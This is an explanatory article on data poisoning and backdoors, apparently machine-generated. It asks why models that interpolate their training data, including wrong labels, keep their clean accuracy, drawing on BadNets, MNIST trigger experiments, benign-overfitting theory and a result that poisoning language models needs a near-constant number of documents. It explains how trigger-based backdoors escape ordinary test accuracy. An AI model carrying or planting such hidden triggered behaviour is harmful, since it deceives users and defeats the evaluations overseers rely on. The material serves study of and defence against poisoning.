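# Why models that fit their training data exactly can absorb poisoned examples without losing accuracy

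## Interpolation, label noise and poisoned data

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples a machine-learning model learns from. Some poisoning makes the model worse at everything, which its owner soon notices. A backdoor is harder to spot because the model behaves normally until an input contains a particular mark, word or context (the trigger), and then it does what the attacker wanted. Researchers have known since at least 2017 that a model can pick up a backdoor from corrupted training examples and still score about as well on ordinary tests as a model trained on clean data. It is less clear why accuracy holds up, but one possible explanation comes from the statistical theory of models that fit all their training data exactly, including the mistakes.

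Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, ran a small, simple version of the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained classifiers on 8,000 images and tested them on 2,000 others. Before training, they put a small white square in the corner of some training images, none of which showed a zero, and changed their labels to "0". The best of their three models was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. It classified 94.75% of the test digits correctly when trained on clean data and 94.80% when 5% of the training images were poisoned, a difference of one digit out of 2,000. When they added the white square to the test digits other than zero, the forest classified all of them as zeros.

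The other two models were linear classifiers, which add up weighted pixel values. One of them, logistic regression, went from 90.05% to 90.10% accuracy on ordinary digits and classified 98.6% of the marked digits as zero. Khan and Abusaqer also poisoned 10% and 20% of the images, and no model's accuracy on ordinary digits changed by more than 1.15 points. Accuracy sometimes fell further on Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing pictures, where the other linear model lost 3.3 points at 20% poisoning. Still, a test on ordinary digits would not have shown a problem with the poisoned forest.

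### Training error, test error and interpolation

A classifier takes an input, such as an image, and returns a label. Training adjusts the classifier's numerical parameters to fit a set of labelled examples. Training error is the share of those examples that the trained classifier gets wrong. Test error is the share of examples held back from training that it gets wrong. Test error matters because it estimates how well the classifier will do on new inputs.

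It estimates something quite specific, though. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out the standard definition. Suppose that inputs and their labels, X and Y, come from some fixed but unknown probability distribution D. The true risk of a classifier h is then

L(h) = P[h(X) ≠ Y], with (X, Y) drawn from D,

which is the chance that h mislabels an example drawn at random from D. Nobody can compute this number, since nobody knows D. But a test set is a sample from D, so the error on the sample is an estimate of the risk.

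A model is overparameterized when it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit the training set. It interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, including any with wrong labels. Label noise means labels that are wrong by chance, with no pattern to the errors.

Statisticians long took an exact fit to noisy data as a bad sign, for sensible reasons. The functions a model can represent under different parameter settings form a class. If that class is too small to fit arbitrary labels, a good fit is evidence that the model has found a real pattern. A good fit is evidence of very little when the class can fit any labels, because the model would have fit nonsense labels equally well. Statistical learning theory makes this precise with a measure called capacity, which is roughly how flexibly a class can fit arbitrary labels. Given enough data, training error is close to true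 risk for every function in the class at once, whatever the data distribution D, if and only if the capacity is finite. Smaller capacity gives a stronger guarantee. Textbooks accordingly draw test error as a U-shaped curve. As capacity grows, test error first falls because the model can express more of the real structure, then rises because it starts to fit the noise.

When labels are noisy, the guarantee is of no use for an interpolating model. Suppose that even the best possible classifier disagrees with the labels at some rate q, because that share of them is wrong. An interpolating model has zero training error, but its true risk is at least q, so the gap between the two is at least q however much data anyone collects. People often overlook a caution from Sterkenburg and colleagues that the theorem shows only that nobody can guarantee in advance, for every possible D, that a model from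 a rich class will predict well. It does not prove that such a model will predict badly.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) drew attention to exact fitting in neural networks by showing that standard image networks can fit random labels. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so that the labels had no relation to the images. The training settings were unchanged. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing gives with ten classes. The same network trained on the true labels also reached 100% on the training set, but its test accuracy was 85.75%, with the usual regularization switched off. On ImageNet, which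 has 1.28 million training images and a thousand classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can match any labelling of n examples in d dimensions. For CIFAR-10, as they prepared it, that comes to about 102,000 weights, and the small Inception network had sixteen times as many parameters. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, but the random-label runs showed that training can find them. Because these networks have enough capacity to memorize their training sets, the classical guarantee gives no useful bound on their error on new data, yet they predict well when trained on real labels.

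Wrong labels can still reduce accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only part of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, but test error rose steadily towards the 90% expected from random guessing as the share of random labels grew. The networks used whatever signal remained and memorized the rest.

How much accuracy a model loses by fitting wrong labels depends on the model. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares five learners on the same artificial task, with 4,096 training examples and about 15% of the labels wrong. All five fitted the noisy labels almost exactly, so training error does not distinguish them, but their error rates on new inputs differed. A single full-depth decision tree's error rate was 13.1 percentage points above that of the best possible classifier, while a random forest's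 was only half a point above. A purpose-built learner, which uses a look-up table for training inputs and a smoothed majority vote for all others, was a tenth of a point above. Fitting noisy labels with so little loss of accuracy is called benign overfitting, and it raises the question of whether something similar happens with poisoned examples.

### Four kinds of bad data

Label noise is accidental. A tired annotator tags a dog as a parrot and later a parrot as a dog, and nothing in the pictures predicts which labels will be wrong. Attackers poison data for a purpose, and researchers usually classify the attacks by that purpose.

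In availability poisoning, the attacker wants the model to fail for everyone. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes an early example in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, in which spam full of words from legitimate mail led filters to start blocking legitimate mail. A cruder attacker can change labels at random, which to the model is the same as label noise. Khan and Abusaqer also tested this, without the white square. When they gave 20% of the training digits a random wrong label, the accuracy of logistic regression fell from 90.05% to 83.0%. NIST notes that availability attacks usually show up in standard performance metrics because the drop is so large, and a seven-point drop would be visible there.

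But the random forest lost only 0.75 points to the same treatment. Random forests commonly fit their training data almost perfectly, so the model closest to interpolation lost the least accuracy, roughly the opposite of what the U-shaped curve suggests. This is a small study with one fixed random seed, so it is weak evidence. But it does show that "wrong labels lower accuracy" is too simple, even for wrong labels with no trigger.

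Targeted poisoning aims to make a model misclassify one chosen input, or a handful. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, explain it with a classifier that separates dogs from parrots. Availability poisoning skews the whole boundary between the two classes, while targeted poisoning changes only a small region around one photograph of a dog, so that the model labels that dog a parrot and still gets nearly everything else right.

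A backdoor attack is more ambitious than a targeted one because it has to work on inputs the attacker has never seen. In the same example, the attacker puts a yellow sticker on a small share of the training images and labels them all "parrot". The trained model then classifies any dog with a yellow sticker as a parrot. Unlike a targeted attack, a backdoor requires the attacker to get the sticker onto the input when the model is in use. Cinà and colleagues also note that the attack assumes the model is flexible enough to learn both the original task and the backdoor task. Such a model does not have to be enormous. Logistic regression on MNIST has 7,850 parameters, fewer than the 8,000 images in Khan and Abusaqer's training set, and it learned the white square easily.

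*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes attacks by the distribution on which the attacker wants errors and the distribution on which the model has to stay accurate. An availability attacker wants errors on the ordinary distribution D and doesn't need the model to stay accurate on any inputs. A targeted attacker wants errors on a few points and accuracy on the rest of D. A backdoor attacker wants accuracy on all of D and errors on a different distribution, made by adding the trigger to inputs from D.

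### Why test accuracy misses a backdoor

Studies of backdoors therefore report both clean accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Khan and Abusaqer measured attack success only on digits other than zero, because labeling a real zero "0" is correct and doesn't show that the attack worked.

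A little arithmetic shows why the first number carries no information about the second. Let p be the share of inputs from D that contain the trigger. Then

test error = (1 − p) × (error without the trigger) + p × (error with the trigger).

The forest trained on 5% poisoned data got 5.2% of ordinary digits wrong and all of the marked ones. If one test image in a hundred had the white square on a digit other than zero, test error would rise from 5.2% to about 6.1%, and a careful developer might look into it. If it were one image in a million, a test set of 2,000 would contain such an image about once in 500 tries. If p is zero, the last term vanishes, however high the error with the trigger is. Collecting more test data from D would not help in that case, because it would only give a more precise estimate of an error rate that doesn't include the backdoor.

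Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first showed such backdoors in modern neural networks in their paper *BadNets*. One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the corner of an MNIST image, and they checked that this corner was dark in every unmarked image, so no clean image contained the trigger. In one version of the attack, the network was trained to label each marked digit as the next one up. It misclassified 0.48% of clean digits, compared with 0.50% for a network trained only on clean data, and gave the attacker's chosen label to more than 99% of marked digits. They also backdoored a traffic sign detector and tested it on a photograph of a real stop sign near their office, to which they had stuck a yellow Post-it note. The detector reported a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

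Accuracy on clean images sometimes fell. With one of the traffic-sign triggers it dropped from 90.0% to 87.1%, and on the digits the clean error grew as Gu and colleagues raised the share of poisoned images. "No loss of accuracy" usually means a loss too small to cause concern.

### Three possible explanations

Accuracy measured on inputs without triggers does not include errors on triggered inputs. But this does not explain why the errors stay confined to triggered inputs, since poisoned and clean examples change the same parameters during training. Random wrong labels on a fifth of the digits lower logistic regression's accuracy by seven points, while wrong labels on the same share of digits, each marked with a white square, lower it by a quarter of a point. It remains to explain why training on poisoned data leaves the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs largely unchanged, and whether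 the explanation is the same for a digit classifier and a large language model.

There are three possible explanations for why a model can absorb poisoned examples without losing accuracy. The first, from the theory of benign overfitting, is that an overparameterized model fits each wrong label in a spike, a region around one training point so narrow that ordinary inputs almost never fall in it. The second is that the poison is too small a share of the training data to shift the model on ordinary inputs. In language models that share can be tiny, because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as the training set grows, according to *Poisoning attacks on LLMs require a near-constant number of poison samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The third is that the model learns a general rule about the trigger alongside the rule for its ordinary task, and the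 trigger rule applies only to inputs that never occur in clean data. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) describes this as "learning two classifiers in one".

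## The first account: wrong labels are fitted in narrow spikes

A model that fits a wrong label exactly must give the wrong answer on that training example, but it can still give the right answer everywhere else. According to the spike account, models trained on poisoned data do both. Statisticians have proved that some models behave this way, or come very close, when labels are wrong by chance. Their proofs also show that the result depends heavily on the model and the data.

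### A learner that memorizes and smooths

The simplest example is memorize-and-smooth, the purpose-built learner that performed best in Nikolaou's comparison. That comparison used an artificial task in which each input has one informative feature with eight possible values and 16 binary features unrelated to the label. The correct label depends only on whether the informative feature is in the upper or lower half of its range. Noise then flips the label with probability 0.2 when the informative feature is even and 0.1 when it is odd.

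Memorize-and-smooth looks up training inputs in a table. For any other input, it returns the majority label among the training examples with the same informative value. With 4,096 examples and eight values, about 512 examples share each value. At most about a fifth of them have wrong labels, so the majority label is practically always correct.

There are 524,288 possible inputs, so fewer than 0.8% of them are in the table, and about 15% of the stored labels are wrong. A new input therefore gets a memorized mistake about once in 850 tries. That agrees with the excess risk that Nikolaou measured, 0.001, where excess risk means the learner's error rate minus that of the best possible classifier. The table gives the results for all five learners:

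| Learner | Expressed information (bits) | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Memorize-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

(Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. The nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the closest training example.)

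Nikolaou explains the differences with two quantities, storage and expression. Storage measures how much a model retains about its training labels that nobody could work out from the inputs alone. In this task each label contains 0.595 bits of noise on average. An interpolating model reproduces its training labels when run on the training inputs, so it must hold all of that noise, which is 4,096 × 0.595, or about 2,437 bits. This is true of every interpolating model, so storage can't explain why some predict better than others.

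Expression is the part of this information that reaches predictions on new inputs. Pick one new input x, retrain the learner many times on fresh samples, and write down its prediction at x each time. The expressed information is the entropy of those predictions,

V(x) = H(h_W(x)),

where h_W(x) is the prediction of the trained model W. It is zero if every sample leads to the same prediction and one bit if the two labels come up equally often.

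With two classes, an exact formula relates expression to excess risk. Let η be the probability that the label at x is 1, and let π be the chance that a retrained copy's prediction at x differs from the learner's most common one. If the most common prediction is correct, the excess risk at x is |2η − 1| × π. The nearest-neighbour rule copies a single noisy label, so with unlimited data its π equals the noise rate, which is 0.2 for half the inputs and 0.1 for the other half. Its excess risk then tends to ½ × 0.6 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.10, and at 4,096 examples it is a little higher. In a random forest, each tree memorizes, but averaging over the trees removes most of the memorized mistakes. This may be why Khan and Abusaqer's forest lost so little accuracy when a fifth of the digits had random labels.

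The example has limits that matter for poisoning. Nikolaou designed memorize-and-smooth for this one task, and its majority vote requires knowing in advance which feature is informative. An ordinary neural network with 512 hidden units, trained until it fit its training data exactly, did worse with more data. Its excess risk rose from 0.051 with 256 examples to 0.075 with 4,096.

Smoothing also fails to remove errors that lean in one direction, and an attacker's errors usually do. Suppose noise turns 0 into 1 with probability ρ₀ and 1 into 0 with probability ρ₁. A learner that averages perfectly will then predict 1 whenever the true probability of a 1 exceeds

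(½ − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

If ρ₀ is 0.2 and ρ₁ is zero, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.375. Every input whose true probability lies between 0.375 and 0.5 then gets the wrong answer, even without a spike.

### Adding spikes to a smooth predictor

A look-up table is an extreme case of a more general construction. In their survey of the theory, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, write an interpolating prediction rule as a sum,

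f(x) = f₀(x) + Δ(x).

Here f₀ is a smooth function that predicts well, and Δ is a spiky function that equals yᵢ − f₀(xᵢ) at each training point xᵢ. If the average size of Δ over new inputs goes to zero as the training set grows, f passes through every noisy label and predicts as well as f₀ does. Adding a Δ constructed by hand can turn any predictor into an interpolating one.

The Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which dates from 1964, is a less contrived example. It predicts with a weighted average of the training labels, giving nearby examples more weight. If the weight grows without limit as the distance shrinks to zero, the average passes exactly through every training label. A separate setting, the bandwidth, controls how far the averaging reaches. With the right bandwidth, the error on new inputs shrinks as the training set grows, at the fastest rate any method can achieve for functions of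 the same smoothness. Training error is zero at every bandwidth, so it can't be used to choose one.

In regression with noisy labels, overfitting is benign when a model's training error and excess risk both go to zero. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) proves that such a model's errors at the training points reproduce the noise, while the share of new inputs on which it is off by more than any fixed amount goes to zero. Those inputs don't have to lie close to the training points, although small local corrections are one way to make their share vanish.

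### How minimum-norm regression hides label noise

None of this shows that ordinary training produces harmless spikes. The best-understood case in which it does is linear regression with more coordinates than examples. The prediction at x is the inner product of x with a weight vector θ, and infinitely many values of θ fit the training labels exactly. Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) gives the conditions under which this solution predicts almost as well as the best possible linear rule.

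Suppose the inputs vary a lot in a few directions, called the signal, and only slightly in a great many others, called the tail. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances along these directions. When the tail has enough directions, the tail parts of any two examples are nearly at right angles, so changing the tail weights to correct the prediction for one example hardly affects the prediction for another.

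This has a helpful side effect on the signal. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin show that the weights on the top k directions come out approximately as if someone had chosen them to minimize

‖X_k θ − y‖² + γ‖θ‖²,

where X_k holds the signal coordinates of the training inputs, y holds the labels, and γ is the total variance of the tail. This is ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large weights and so avoids chasing individual labels. Nobody put the penalty in. It comes from the tail, and the tail also fits whatever the ridge regression leaves over, including the label noise.

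To say when this works, Bartlett and colleagues define two "effective ranks" of the directions after the k-th:

r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ_{k+1}² + λ_{k+2}² + …)

Both count directions, with less credit for those of smaller variance. If the tail consists of p directions with equal variance, both are equal to p. The border between signal and tail, k*, is the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times the number of examples n. Overfitting is benign if three ratios go to zero as n grows:

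- r₀/n, the total variance of the inputs, measured in units of the strongest direction's variance, per training example. If this is large, the hidden ridge penalty can swamp the signal, and the model underestimates the real pattern.
- k*/n, the number of signal directions per training example. The model has to estimate a weight for each of these from noisy labels, as in ordinary regression, and every estimate costs some accuracy.
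- n/R_{k*}, the number of training examples per effective tail direction. The tail needs far more directions than there are examples, with roughly similar variances, so that the noise spreads thinly.

Label noise with variance σ² contributes σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}) to the excess risk, up to constant factors. This is a lower bound as well as an upper bound, so label noise necessarily harms a model without a large tail.

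If the inputs have infinitely many directions with fixed variances 1/(k^α ln^β(k+1)), overfitting is benign only when α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. The conditions for benign overfitting are much easier to meet when the number of directions is finite and grows faster than the number of examples, n. The main variances can then fall very quickly, provided that every direction also has a small, equal amount of extra variance. The total extra variance must be small compared with n, but not exponentially small.

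### One hundred unrelated flips

For example, suppose there are 1,000 training examples with labels +1 and −1, one signal coordinate with variance 100, and 10,000 tail coordinates with variance 1. Then r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} are all small. Since r₀ is 10,100/100 = 101, r₀/n is about 0.1. There is one signal direction, so k*/n is 0.001. The tail has an effective rank of 10,000, so n/R_{k*} is 0.1.

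Now flip 100 of the labels, and suppose that the signal coordinate still predicts the correct +1 or −1 everywhere. At each flipped example the prediction is off by 2, and the tail has to supply the correction. Write xᵢ for the tail coordinates of a flipped example. The smallest change in the tail weights that moves the prediction at xᵢ by 2 is

2xᵢ / ‖xᵢ‖²,

and ‖xᵢ‖² is about 10,000, because it is the sum of 10,000 squares that average 1.

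At a fresh input x, the same change moves the prediction by 2(xᵢ · x)/10,000. The inner product xᵢ · x is a sum of 10,000 independent terms, each equally likely to be positive or negative, so its typical size is only √10,000 = 100. So the prediction moves by about 2 × 100/10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth of the change at the flipped training point.

The 100 flips together don't move a fresh prediction by 100 × 0.02 = 2. If the flipped examples are unrelated to each other, some push the prediction up and others push it down, and the typical total is √100 × 0.02 = 0.2. A prediction of +1 or −1 changes sign only if something moves it by more than 1, five times that typical amount. If the shifts follow a bell curve, this happens to fewer than one fresh input in a million. (The calculation leaves out small adjustments that keep the other training examples at their own labels.)

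The effective rank gives the same shift. The squares of the 100 corrections add up to 400, and dividing by a rank of 10,000 gives 0.04, whose square root is 0.2. A hundred times as many tail coordinates would cut the shift to 0.02, but would also make the hidden ridge penalty a hundred times larger, so the signal would need to be stronger to offset it.

The prediction is a linear function of the input, so its graph has no literal spikes. A flipped example would shift the prediction by about 1 for a new input that agreed with it in half of its tail coordinates, and by gradually less as the agreement got weaker. The affected region is narrow only in the sense that new inputs almost never fall in it, because independent inputs in 10,000 dimensions almost never resemble each other that closely. The cancellation also depends on the flipped examples having nothing in common, which is not true of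 poisoned examples that share a trigger.

The choice of the smallest Euclidean norm matters as well. Other training methods favour other solutions: in some settings Adam, a very widely used optimizer, picks the solution whose largest single weight is as small as possible. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, extend the theory to many such norms and to inputs that need not follow a bell curve. For the Euclidean norm, with tail coordinates of equal variance s² and a signal of ordinary strength, their condition is

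s² × (number of tail coordinates) ≪ n ≪ (number of tail coordinates).

So the tail must have many coordinates but little total variance, as in the earlier result. The proofs cover most of the norms in the family studied, but not the sum of the absolute values of the weights. When the inputs are random plus and minus signs, the solution that minimizes this sum can have an excess risk that grows with the logarithm of n. So two solutions that interpolate the same noisy data can differ greatly in how much the noise harms them.

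### When the number of dimensions stays fixed

In regression, flipped labels do little harm because the tail has far more coordinates than there are examples. But real inputs don't gain coordinates as the data set grows. An MNIST digit always has 784 pixels, so as more digits are added, they get closer together and it becomes harder to fit each label without changing the predictions for nearby inputs.

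*Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) studies this case for kernel regression. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are, and the method predicts with a weighted sum of a new input's similarities to the training examples. The results also apply to very wide neural networks whose weights barely change during training, because these networks behave like kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel.

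Their main negative theorem assumes that the inputs fill a bounded region fairly evenly, in a fixed number of dimensions, and that the labels are a smooth function of the inputs plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². It applies to any fitted function that meets two conditions. First, the function's training error is below σ² by some constant fraction, so it has fitted part of the noise but need not interpolate the data. Second, its derivatives are not much larger than interpolating the data with a standard kernel requires. The excess risk of every such function stays above a constant times σ², however large the training set gets.

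If n training points share a fixed volume, each has a neighbourhood of about 1/n of the total. A function that is wrong at a training point, and isn't unusually steep there, stays wrong over a constant fraction of that neighbourhood. The number of noisy points is roughly proportional to n, so the wrong regions add up to a share of the space that doesn't shrink as n grows.

Haas and colleagues prove the same for the neural tangent kernels of fully connected networks with ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. When such networks are very wide and fit noise in a fixed dimension, their spikes are too broad to be harmless. This is consistent with the steady loss of accuracy that Zhang and colleagues saw as they randomized more of the CIFAR-10 labels, though their networks were not idealized in this way.

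*Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) proves a broader negative result. It drops the kernel and considers only how smooth the interpolating function is, using a norm that adds up the sizes of its derivatives. For a range of smoothness levels, if a function interpolates noisy data and its norm is within a factor g of the smallest possible, its excess risk stays above a positive constant as n grows. The proof finds many noisy training points that are well separated from the others, and shows that the function must be wrong throughout a neighbourhood of each.

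Their guaranteed error shrinks as g grows. In three dimensions, with a norm based on the squares of the first two derivatives, it falls as g⁻⁶, so doubling the allowed norm divides the guaranteed error by 64. This allows functions far rougher than interpolation requires.

Haas and colleagues use that room. They add a second, very narrow kernel to an ordinary smooth one:

k(x, x′) = k_smooth(x, x′) + ρ · k_spike(x, x′)

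If the spikes are narrow enough, the spike kernel is 1 between a training point and itself and almost 0 between any two different training points. The interpolating solution is then approximately

f(x) = Σ αᵢ k_smooth(x, xᵢ) + ρ Σ αᵢ k_spike(x, xᵢ), with α = (K + ρI)⁻¹y,

where K is the table of smooth similarities between training points and I is the identity matrix. The first sum is exactly ridge regression with penalty ρ. At training point i, the second sum equals ραᵢ, which is the part of the label that ridge regression failed to fit. Between training points it is almost zero.

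They prove that the excess risk of this solution goes to zero in any fixed dimension d, as long as ρ shrinks slowly enough and the spikes narrow slightly faster than n^(−2/d). The closest pair among n random points is typically about n^(−2/d) apart, so the spikes have to be narrower than the smallest gap in the training set. Together, the spikes cover less than about 1/n of the input space.

Something similar works in a neural network. Haas and colleagues added a small sine wave to the ReLU function, with an amplitude of about 0.014 and a frequency of 100 radians per unit of input. They trained two-layer networks with 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points from a circle. The standard ReLU network interpolated the points too smoothly and predicted badly, while the network with the added sine wave fitted every point with a sharp spike and came close to the best possible test error. Removing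 the sine wave after training, without changing the weights, removed the spikes and left the smooth part.

Park and colleagues get harmless spikes with ordinary ReLU units by changing only the starting weights. A small share of the units start with standard random weights and learn the overall pattern. Each of the rest starts out active only on a tiny cap of the sphere that the inputs come from. On training points that are far enough apart, they show that in the limit of a very wide network, the trained function splits exactly into a global part, which approaches ridge regression, and a set of spikes. If the labels lie between −1 and 1, the typical size of the spikes at a fresh input is at most

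√(n × a^(d−1)),

where a sets the size of the caps. For 1,000 points on an ordinary sphere (d = 3) and a = 0.0001, this is about 0.003, although at its own training point a spike can be hundreds of times larger. They also prove that networks of finite width reach the same result.

This result requires an unusual starting point and a training time that grows roughly as n³. The proof also assumes that the inputs are spread uniformly over the sphere and that the network stays in the "lazy" regime, in which training only reweights features present from the start. So harmless spikes are possible in fixed dimension, but only with a function much steeper than standard kernels or very wide ReLU networks would produce by themselves. The theorems don't cover networks that learn new features during training, as most networks in practical use do.

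Most of the backdoor experiments use classifiers, which have an easier task than regression models. Haas and colleagues note that benign overfitting is more common in classification. A prediction of 0.8 that should be 1 adds to the squared error in regression, but a classifier that uses only the sign is still correct. In the example with 100 flips, a typical shift of 0.2 makes the regression model slightly less accurate and has almost no effect on the classifier's accuracy.

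### Labels that an adversary chooses

The regression theorem of Bartlett and colleagues assumes that the noise averages to zero at every input, so it does not cover an attacker who targets particular examples. Two theorems about classification relax this assumption and allow an adversary to choose which labels to change.

*Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime* (Chatterji and Long, 2020) considers two clouds of points in p dimensions, one centred on a vector μ and the other on −μ. An adversary sees the inputs and can change any labels, as long as the overall share changed is at most a small constant η. The model is the maximum-margin classifier, the linear rule that separates training points with different labels by the widest gap. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches this rule if it runs for long enough.

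They prove that, with high probability, the classifier fits every training label, including the changed ones, and its error on new examples is at most

η + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/p),

where c is a constant. The η is there because this bound also counts disagreement with labels that the adversary has changed in the test data. Measured against the clean labels, the proof leaves only the exponential term. If that term is far below η, the adversary could spend the whole budget on relabelling one recognizable kind of input, and the classifier would still give nearly all new inputs of that kind their clean label.

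This is surprising, because mislabelled examples usually have the largest losses and therefore influence training the most. Chatterji and Long show that in this setting the losses of any two training examples stay within a constant factor of each other, so no mislabelled example has an outsized influence. The classifier fits the wrong labels using the many coordinates unrelated to the class, which play the same role as the tail in regression, and leaves the useful coordinates mostly unchanged.

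The theorem requires the number of dimensions to be at least a constant times n² log n. For the 8,000 digits in Khan and Abusaqer's training set, that is more than 500 million dimensions even if the constant is 1, but each digit has only 784 pixels. The centres of the two clouds also have to be far enough apart. Adding uninformative coordinates eventually does harm. Chatterji and Long simulated 100 training examples with 5% of the labels flipped and up to 3,000 coordinates, 100 of which were informative. Training error was zero in every run, but test error fell at first as they added uninformative coordinates, then rose.

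The second theorem, from *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022), is about neural networks. It assumes nearly the same two clouds, with slightly stricter conditions on their shape, and again lets an adversary change a small constant fraction of the labels. Gradient descent trains only the first layer of a two-layer network, which uses a smoothed "leaky" version of ReLU that lets a reduced signal through for negative inputs. The network fits all the labels, and its error on new examples is at most η + 2exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cp)), where C is a constant.

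The number of dimensions must again be at least on the order of n² log n, so that all training inputs are nearly at right angles to each other. But the network can have any width, and its weights move far from their starting values in the first training step, so the result doesn't rely on the lazy regime. The trained network may still be just a linear classifier. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* deals with data that a straight boundary can separate, and *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023) cites a proof that, under some further assumptions, two-layer leaky ReLU networks trained on such data become linear classifiers.

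Both theorems assume that the adversary can change only the labels, so the inputs keep the distribution they would have had without an attack. They cover an attacker who bribes the annotators, but not one who also adds a white square to the images.

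## The second account: the poison is too small a share to matter

If an attacker corrupts one training example in a million, accuracy on ordinary inputs may stay high because a millionth of the data cannot change much. This explanation assumes a limit on how much error each wrong label can cause, since a model that greatly magnified label noise could lose accuracy even from a tiny share of poison. It does not depend on spikes or a special theory of overparameterized models.

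### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Theorists had mostly asked whether an interpolating model's error approaches the best possible error as the training set grows. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, pointed out that a model can fail this test mildly or completely. Let R* be the error of the best possible predictor. They sort learning methods by where the expected error ends up as the number of examples grows:

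| Regime | Regression (squared error) | Classification with K equally common classes |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | R* | R* |
| Tempered | Above R*, but finite | Above R*, but below 1 − 1/K |
| Catastrophic | Grows without limit | 1 − 1/K, the error of random guessing |

Mallinar and colleagues tested where neural networks belong by flipping a share of the training labels, training networks until they fit every label, and measuring the error on correctly labelled test images. They repeated this with increasingly large training sets. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (animals against vehicles), the networks were tempered, meaning the wrong labels reduced accuracy somewhat and more data did not eliminate the loss. Across their classification tasks, as the training sets grew, the plots of test error against the share of flipped labels approached straight lines with a slope of about one, so flipping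 1% of the labels eventually added about one percentage point of error. Mallinar and colleagues had no theoretical explanation for this slope, and all their data sets were moderate in size.

Networks trained with early stopping came close to benign behaviour, with low test error even at sizeable noise levels, but they did not interpolate. In a simple regression task, a network first learned the overall pattern, and its test error rose as it later fitted the noise.

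Accuracy can fall by much less than one point for each 1% of labels that are wrong. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiment with random wrong labels, logistic regression lost about 0.35 points per 1%, and the random forest lost about 0.04.

Mallinar and colleagues calculated how much fitting noisy labels exactly increases the test error of kernel regression. A kernel has a list of eigenvalues, which measure how readily the method fits successively more complicated patterns. If the i-th eigenvalue is i^(−α), with α above 1, and the label noise has variance σ², the test error approaches ασ² as the training set grows. That exceeds the best possible error, σ², by (α − 1)σ². For very wide ReLU networks on d-dimensional data, α is 1 + 1/d, so the excess is σ²/d, or a tenth of the noise variance in ten dimensions. This agrees with Haas and colleagues' proof that such networks cannot overfit benignly in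 a fixed dimension, but it also shows that the harm can be small. The eigenvalues of the popular Gaussian kernel fall faster than any power of i, and its overfitting is catastrophic, meaning that the test error becomes an ever larger multiple of σ² as the training set grows. The calculation relies on an approximation from statistical physics that nobody had made fully rigorous, but simulations agreed with it.

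The regime can even depend on the measure of error. Karhadkar and colleagues cite a proof that overfitting in small networks with a single input is tempered in absolute error but catastrophic in squared error. Squaring gives much more weight to a few very large mistakes.

### One exponent, three regimes

The Nadaraya–Watson estimator, the weighted average from the 1960s, can show all three kinds of behaviour when only one setting changes. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, its interpolating version predicts

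h(x) = sign( Σ yᵢ / ‖x − xᵢ‖^β ).

The method predicts by a weighted vote of the training labels, and the exponent β controls how quickly a label's weight falls with distance. The method fits every training label for any value of β.

Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, analysed what happens when each training label is flipped at random with probability p. The effect depends on whether β is above, equal to or below the number of dimensions, d. The distance to the i-th nearest training example grows roughly as i^(1/d), so its vote has a weight of about i^(−β/d).

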